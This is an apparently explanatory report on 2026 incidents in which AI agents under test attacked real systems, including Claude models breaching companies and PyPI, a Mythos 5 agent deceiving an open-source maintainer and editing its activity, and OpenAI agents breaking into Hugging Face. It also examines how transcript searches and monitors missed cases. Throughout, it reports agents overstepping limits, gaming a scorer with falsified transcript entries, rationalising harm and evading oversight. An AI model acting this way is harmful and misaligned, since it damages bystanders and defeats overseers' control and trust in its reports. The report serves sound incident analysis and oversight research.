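In another experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from the original run one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them. Anthropic had suggested in July that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's account, and describes the model's reasoning as biased towards finishing the task.

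Reminders of the limits helped, but the effect wore off quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but in 40% when it had taken three turns since that message.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged the target, which it did in 67% of replays instead of 69%. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An internal research model had looked for new targets after its assigned one shut down. When the researchers gave it an approved way to abandon a broken task, it did so in every replay, within four turns of discovering the shutdown. These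 replays suggest that an explicit exit is a simple precaution that would prevent some attacks.

The replays are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model would misbehave. Each one began partway through a run that was already going wrong, which may have made the model more likely to continue. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the responses from outside systems, and AI graders classified the results. The results also depended heavily on which transcript was replayed. Claude Opus 5 refused to take the next harmful step in every replay of the PyPI transcript, but almost never refused in replays of the internal research model's transcript.

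### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic built simulations based on its own incidents and those of other organisations to see what models would do from a fresh start. An AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The first test, run 150 times, was a hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Another gave models ordinary technical work that they could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. The last was a simplified version of the July attack on Hugging Face. The table shows the percentage of runs in which selected models took the forbidden action.

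| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the real incident joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. The Claude models may be less inclined to do this than OpenAI's were, or the simplified version may have left out something that mattered, such as the presence of hundreds of other agents. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, which supports the argument that training matters.

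In the hacking exercise, whenever a model did severe harm, its reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The test overstates the danger if a model attacks because it has worked out that nobody can get hurt, and understates it if a model behaves well because it suspects that someone is checking. The same set of results can contain both errors, and nobody knows how large either one is.

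Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test helps only a little. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but they acknowledge that a model can recognise one without saying so.

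A harmful act in a simulation can still matter even if the model knew it was in one. Mythos 5 also called its surroundings a simulation when it was on the real internet. A model that allows itself to do harm whenever it concludes that nothing is real is safe only if that conclusion is reliable, and the PyPI case shows that the conclusion is unreliable.

Tests can also miss a problem. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct. None of its tests at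 the time had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers usually measure hacking ability without the filters that would block hacking requests from customers, because a blocked test would reveal little about the model. Tests of research models also tend to use short, generic instructions rather than a product's instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran under these conditions, so it is unclear how differently they would have behaved in a product.

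After the incident, OpenAI used ExploitGym, the hacking tasks the agents had been working on, to compare its usual research setup with the harness and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) from one of its products. In preliminary experiments, the product setup could cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI's report names the product as Codex, its coding agent, in one place and as ChatGPT in another, and doesn't give the number of runs with the result.

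The figure is a ratio between the two setups, so it doesn't give the attack rate in either. For example, if agents attacked outside systems in 20% of runs under the research setup, they would do so in fewer than 0.2% under the product setup. That would be a large improvement, and it counts against the view that these models will try to break out regardless of their instructions. But a hundredfold reduction from about 700 attackers would still leave about seven, and in July agents learned from what others had already discovered.

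The comparison also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it cannot show which of them caused the effect. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Anthropic's reminders became much less effective within three turns, but they came after the model had already misbehaved, whereas a system prompt is there from the start. Good instructions may be better at preventing an agent from trying something forbidden than at getting it to stop. Testing this would take long runs on impossible tasks, with the product's instructions in place throughout.

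### A test that reached real people

AISI's July exercise was meant to test what agents could do, but it accidentally produced evidence of whether they would stay within their limits. The institute was comparing two simulated networks on which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. It turned off the developers' filters and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

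A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind.

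This is stronger evidence than a simulation can provide in one respect, because the maintainer was a real person and the agent tried to deceive them without being told to. It is weaker in others. The prompt did not forbid social engineering (tricking people into giving access or approval). In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its limits, though in others the agent had all the instructions it needed and still overstepped. AISI cannot say exactly when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Nearly all the actions came from one connected effort, so the figure of 19 makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

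The actions were out of scope, but none of the agents broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The activity began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but it was the maintainer's caution that stopped the malicious code.

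AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which used to be the default, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. These measures protect bystanders, but they make it harder to measure how inclined agents are to exceed their limits. A test without access to real websites has to use imitations, and any flaw in them is one more sign to the model that its actions have no real consequences.

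## Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

AISI learned what Claude Mythos 5 was doing because a security system detected unusual traffic during the runs. Anthropic found its own incidents later by searching stored transcripts, some of them months old. Most of what it has disclosed about Claude's conduct on real systems comes from such searches, so those disclosures leave out anything the searches missed.

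### How a transcript search works

A developer may store hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a single one can contain more than a thousand actions, so nobody can read them all. Suppose the tour company wants to know whether its agent has ever bought a ticket without permission. It first chooses which runs to search, perhaps all those from the past year in which the agent had the payment card. Then it filters them for signs of a purchase, using either a list of keywords, such as "order confirmed", or a classifier, a program (often a language model) that sorts text by content. Finally, people read the flagged runs, usually with help from another model, and decide which cases are real.

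The search can miss a case at any of these steps. Staff choose runs based on what they believe about them, so if they skip those in which the agent supposedly had no card, they will miss the one where somebody left the card details in a shared file. A filter catches only what its designers thought of, so one that looks for "order confirmed" will miss a receipt in Norwegian. Filters can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic overlooked a classifier gap related to chemical and biological weapons for eleven months.

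Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially when they expect most flags to be false alarms. Anthropic found this in a related task, vetting its models' training environments. Automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but reviewers dismissed the flags, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

It makes sense to start with as many runs as possible and a filter that flags too much, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to review, while a case dropped early never reaches the people who would have recognised it.

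### Three incidents in July

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. When staff found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved.

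The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the incidents occurred in six of them. In each, the model was playing capture-the-flag, a standard hacking exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden data. The target company was supposed to be fictional.

Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real website and broke into it. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents. Anthropic added in its September account that the model deleted records.

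Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to open the account it needed to publish its malicious package on PyPI. It looked for a phone number to register an email address, then for money to pay for the number, and finally found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number. When a security company's scanner installed the package, the scanner leaked login details, and the model used them to get into the company's database. The session timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package.

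In the remaining incident, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later inferred that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

All the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online. In a correction, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment. That description is fair for most of the runs, but slightly less accurate for Mythos 5, which got online with credentials it had discovered during the exercise.

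Nobody noticed at the time because both firms thought the environments were sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. In August it added that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. Even an alert defender at one of the affected organisations would have had little reason to suspect an AI developer, because Claude had used the same basic techniques as ordinary criminals.

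Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, whether or not it had a live connection or any difficulty with its assigned target, so this rate is not the chance that Claude attacks an outsider when it is able to. In AISI's exercise, where internet access was deliberately on, Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Other differences between the tests, including the choice of models, contributed to that gap, but opportunity probably explains much of it. A useful estimate of Claude's inclination would need the number of runs with both a live connection and a task the model could not finish as intended, which Anthropic's July report doesn't give.

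### The wider search and a new explanation

In its July review, Anthropic used AI agents to search the material, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed the set of transcripts containing the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The search covered every transcript from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents (helpers that one agent starts to do part of its work). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these 481 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged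 transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

An agent's excuses do not affect the first scan, which counts any public address in the transcript as a sign of internet access, even if the agent has called the whole internet a simulation. Claude's review is easier to mislead. In a separate test, Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the incident transcripts. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they were misled by the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The September search did find that case, but staff already knew about it and would have noticed if it had been missing. They could not have made the same check for an unknown case with equally persuasive reasoning.

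The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on such a scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. It also argues that the fault lies in the evaluation supply chain, rather than in four separate failures by models, because one partner had built all the evaluations involved. This largely explains how the agents got online, but Anthropic had trouble with its own environments too. When it ran monitors over recent internal evaluations, it found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems. A faulty environment also doesn't explain why an agent that gets online goes on to break into a company.

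Anthropic's answer to that question changed over the summer. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On 31 August it described them as a failure of operational security that also involved two alignment problems. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. In recklessness, it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

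By then, lawmakers had already received the earlier explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record on AI safety. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled the matter better.

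Some of the evidence for the new explanation comes from replays of edited transcripts. Anthropic also paused the original Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the malicious package, it said this was possible in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It had seen more and more signs in between that it was on the real internet, which should have made an honest mistake harder to maintain. The growing denial fits biased reasoning much better than an honest mistake.

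Biased reasoning explains some cases better than others. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, which is closer to recklessness. The research model's decision to stop was one of the reasons for Anthropic's "cautious optimism" in July, but it now looks partly like luck, because the model continued its attack in most of the replays.

The July explanation had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. A transcript is good evidence of what an agent did, because it contains the commands and their results, but it is weaker evidence of why, because there it relies mainly on the agent's own account.

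### Agents that were supposed to be online

The September search suited evaluations that should have been offline, where any public web address is suspicious. But many agents are meant to use the web, so their transcripts are full of addresses. To find misconduct in those transcripts, somebody has to judge what the agent did on each site.

Anthropic disclosed several such cases on 9 October, from evaluations and internal use of Claude. Some agents exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and some submitted sensitive forms. Others worked around restrictions to get data that required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their page-fetching tool. Anthropic describes most of this as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This behaviour is expected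 under the argument about training when a scorer rewards only the result.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked it not to. The decision is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the company's descriptions against the sites' own records.

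The false murder tip is an exception because the Philadelphia police have spoken about it publicly. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. One page was the police department's site for unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's form as though it might have information about a case. A keyword filter would have had trouble distinguishing that submission from a newsletter signup.

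Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune reports that the tip was marked as spam and never went beyond the website's own records. It did little harm, but not because of Anthropic's oversight. A more convincing tip might have got past the spam filter, and detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them that a model had made it up.

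Anthropic says the October cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents. They therefore don't contradict the September result, which was only that Anthropic had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. That result didn't rule out less severe misconduct by Claude on the internet, and the cases Anthropic disclosed a month later included some, such as the false tip, which was already seven weeks old when the September result came out.

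### The claim that Claude never hid its actions

In the September assessment, Anthropic states that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in the four incidents. If true, this is reassuring, because it means the company was looking for agents that had not tried to hide the evidence. But the claim is based mainly on the same transcripts, and an agent that had hidden something well might leave a transcript that showed no sign of it.

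How much this matters depends on the kind of concealment. To delete a log, an agent usually has to issue a command, which the harness records. To remove that record, the agent would also have to alter the transcript, which it normally cannot do without access to where the operator stores it. Anthropic ran these evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. It also examined the three main incidents far more closely than a routine search would. An open attempt to destroy evidence would probably have come to light.

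Concealment by omission is harder to rule out. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note operators would not read. The company calls the effect small, but a model's own account is weak evidence of its openness if the model is more candid when it thinks its overseers are not reading. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

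None of this proves that the model was being deceptive, and Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading. Tools for examining the model's internal state gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less certain than it sounded. Anthropic had disclosed in August that it accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. It is not known whether that happened here, but the possibility is a reason for caution about any search that relies on models' written reasoning.

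Even if the claim is correct, it is narrow. The September assessment left out AISI's tests, in which an agent running on Mythos 5, after being challenged, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The same model can therefore hide what it has done, and Anthropic's evidence shows at most that nobody has found it doing so in the four incidents.

Records kept outside Anthropic would provide a better check. PyPI, the security company and the other affected organisations may hold server logs that the agents could not reach, and these could show deletions or changes that a script made without printing them. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR wide access for an investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, including interviews with staff and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This would help show whether the company has read its transcripts fairly, but it would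 be less useful for finding anything the transcripts never recorded.

### METR's review of the risk report

A clean search of past runs is one part of a larger argument that a company's models are safe to use. Anthropic makes that argument in its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026). In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most of what remains. It rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also disclosed an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

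On 20 October, METR published an outside assessment of that section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

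Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore less comforting than it sounds. A judgement that rests on a model's limited ability has to be made again for every stronger model, and as ability grows, safety would have to depend on other things, including good monitoring. There are also doubts about whether the company would notice a higher risk, so the fact that it has not noticed one is less reassuring.

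The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors or search the transcripts themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They could have been too harsh if Anthropic had better evidence that it left out of the report. But the report was the company's own case for low risk, so a reader would expect it to include the strongest evidence available.

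More access would help reviewers, but the public may still not see what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR had a high level of access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind those conclusions.

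## The Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed from three sets of records

Readers have to take much of Anthropic's account of its incidents on trust, because the company holds most of the records. The July attack on Hugging Face is easier to check. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own system logs, and Hugging Face had logs from the servers under attack. A small team from METR and Redwood Research then examined a large share of OpenAI's records and published its own findings. None of these sources covers the whole event, but comparing them can reveal some of the gaps in each.

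### The attack

On 7 July OpenAI resumed testing agents on ExploitGym, whose hacking tasks each specify the flaw to use. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. Some agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. On 8 July, agents set up a message board. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

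Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the research paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how it worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

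On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had exposed in a public dataset. Early the next morning, an agent extracted secrets from one of the company's production servers, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on the company's systems. In less than 13 hours, agents went from that first foothold to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

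Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents trying to alert a person. They found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did. Operators therefore have to detect this kind of behaviour without the agents' help.

### Warnings before the attack

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the intrusion.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
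|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no action |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were probing the internal network and using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After agents had overloaded the package service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |

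The June alert is the most troubling. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed. Part of the company therefore had the important facts a week before the leaders who needed them.

Some of the people responsible noticed the agents' behaviour before July but misjudged how serious it was. A monitor's log can show that an alert went out on 27 June, but an investigator would need the messages and notes that staff wrote at the time to learn why somebody decided to let the run continue.

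After the outage, responders addressed the weakness they had found by removing a login shared by many agents, blocking the vulnerable parts of the service and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Three early attempts to get online through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website again, and they later used other, previously unknown flaws. Responders had treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software, although the agents had already spent weeks looking for any way out.

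OpenAI's account also suggests that the delay helped cause what followed. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents could use the earlier message board and get online through the package service. When testing resumed, agents running on this model set up a new board. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both increased over one of the training runs that produced the model. In at least some cases, training rewarded agents for getting round the limits. Acting on the May warning might therefore have kept the model from learning some of this behaviour, as well as closing one route to the internet. This is hard to prove, because the model also learned to collaborate from authorised training exercises.

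In another episode, on 26 May, agents in a separate research project with limited web access used exposed login details to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. This is OpenAI's earliest confirmed case of agents writing a file to an outside platform. The company says it has no evidence connecting the episode to the July attack, but it looks more significant in hindsight because it shows that agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the attack.

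The security expert Bruce Schneier has asked why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the US law against computer crime. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the case to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out. The agents' reasoning is unlikely to settle whether the company is guilty. What staff knew on 27 June and 5 July would probably matter more, but the METR and Redwood inquiry did not examine how OpenAI responded.

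### Hugging Face's record of the attackers

Hugging Face found the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its security system uses a language model to separate warning signs from routine activity, and several signs together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but said the company did not know which model powered them. It suggested the model could be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download.

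The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. These filters hindered only the defenders, because the agents had attacked without them. The company's staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what they say would usually take days.

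Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account from 27 July, explains how the company investigated. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or exactly 17,613 according to the animated replay published with it. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the company rebuilt these actions mainly from logs the agents had left on someone else's machine, rather than from its own server logs.

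That machine was an outside sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents broke into the customer's sandbox, though not into Modal's own systems, and used it as a base. While shutting down the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, then matched them with records from its own platform.

Having both records makes the reconstruction more reliable. The agents controlled the sandbox and could have changed its logs, but a false entry there would probably not have matched the records from Hugging Face's servers. The agents also gained high-level access to some of those servers, so the check is imperfect, but misleading the investigators would have required consistent changes to records at two companies.

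The figure of 17,600 is a minimum. Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs and decoded most of the agents' scrambled programs. OpenAI's report also describes agents reaching Hugging Face through other services, and those requests might not appear in the sandbox's logs.

Hugging Face also could not tell how many agents were involved. Its summary refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues later found that about 700 had taken part. Many agents sending commands through one machine can look like a single attacker. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions, but the agents' reasoning in the transcripts suggests that most of them wanted information about the scorer. The transcripts are better evidence of motive, because server logs can show which files an agent opened but not what it hoped to find.

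The server logs are better evidence of harm. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and that no other customer models, datasets or packages were affected. OpenAI's transcripts support this account, since they show agents searching for and copying private test data. The two companies reached similar conclusions from different records, which makes a large undiscovered theft of unrelated customer data less likely.

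Independent researchers later rebuilt more than 80,000 programs and fragments that agents had stored in public web links, and described them in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September. Hugging Face told them that it already had this material, but it had not known about that list of links. The links had stayed online for over two months, and some contained login details that the company had since cancelled.

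Swarm traces also reports that agents tried to use other language models through Hugging Face. Such access could help an agent escape its operator's control, but the attempts do not show that any agent was trying to keep operating after its run ended. An agent might equally have been trying to get another model's help with its task.

### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody involved seems to have realised that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

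OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face because other agents later broke further into the company's own infrastructure. The discovery began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity by accounts in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says this activity had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a company store, including login details for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline does not record any use of those details, but the episode shows that a slow response can give agents a chance to interfere with the systems monitoring them.

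On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had kept in an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

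Two matching credentials were a strong clue but not proof, since more than one attacker can hold the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its evidence, along with the network name of OpenAI's package service. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use both. OpenAI's own records supplied the connection by showing that a Hugging Face server exposed its secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and that stolen credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes later.

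The attribution was sound, but it depended on evidence that could have been lost. If Hugging Face had replaced the stolen credentials without keeping a record of them, or if the agents had deleted the files in the storage account, OpenAI might have closed the July alert as an internal problem. Hugging Face would still have had its record of 17,600 actions, but it might not have been able to identify the attacker.

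By then OpenAI had little left to stop at Hugging Face. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents had suddenly stopped running, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which process it was or why it ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI should be able to explain the earlier stop from its records of when it starts and ends runs.

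Ending every related run at OpenAI took longer. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the family of models involved. They later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that this version was misbehaving, but a company cannot reliably stop its agents if its list of running models is incomplete.

### What the outside investigators could see

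The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, which greatly changed what they could find.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts on their first visit, and OpenAI soon gave them about 200 more. To find out how complete this collection was, they later picked messages at random from the agents' board and tried to trace each one to a transcript in the collection. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the collection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

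For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Some were already in the earlier collection, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators discovered only from this fuller set that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A report written after the planned two days could have described the available evidence accurately and still missed this finding, one of the most important of the inquiry.

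The investigators then repeated their check on the larger set. They took 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it identified the likely author but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message to anyone.

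Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. They estimate that the transcripts record less of it, a bit over 90%, because some ended early or had gaps.

With one failure in a sample of 100, the true share of messages by missing authors could plausibly be as high as about 5%, or some 3,000 of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages. That is too few to change the overall account, but easily enough to hide one agent that did something unusual.

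The check also could not sample an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board, because it starts from messages there. OpenAI's search for users of the board might have missed such an agent too. The earlier collection reduces this risk somewhat, since OpenAI chose those transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including on a smaller board they had started about five hours before the main one, but the investigators' scans suggest that these other channels carried only a small minority of the messages.

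Agents may have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because a day earlier they had gained access that could have let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to do this earlier but never succeed. They think significant changes are unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to confirm this.

The records also have a gap before the attack. The inquiry officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI assured them that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI kept the old package service's storage when it took the service offline, so some earlier messages may still exist even though the rebuilt service started empty.

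The transcripts lacked a time for each action, which made them harder to compare with other records. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though one was wrong by about nine hours. This is accurate enough to establish the order of the main events, but it would be risky to rely on a single estimated time to prove that one agent learned something from another.

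### Falsified entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained a result that an agent had deliberately falsified. In one case, an ordinary command is followed by output that it could not have produced. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests of a technique that the agents hoped would persuade the scorer they had solved their tasks properly. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents were trying to fool human investigators with it.

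The true number is probably higher. The AI system that searched for falsified entries missed some that the investigators found in other ways, including some by the agent that started the message board. The investigators also looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no evidence. They argue that agents would have needed to progress from crude tests to perfect concealment, and that some cases in between should have turned up. This is reasonable, but it relies on the same imperfect search to find those cases.

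Other features of the transcripts make a large deception less likely. The agents had to take visible steps before they could falsify anything, and their written reasoning remained in the record. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that agents had manipulated this reasoning to fool the scorer. Hugging Face's logs offer a separate check, because the company's servers might have recorded a command that an agent had hidden from the transcripts. Comparing the two sets of records entry by entry would be a much stronger test than searching the transcripts again.

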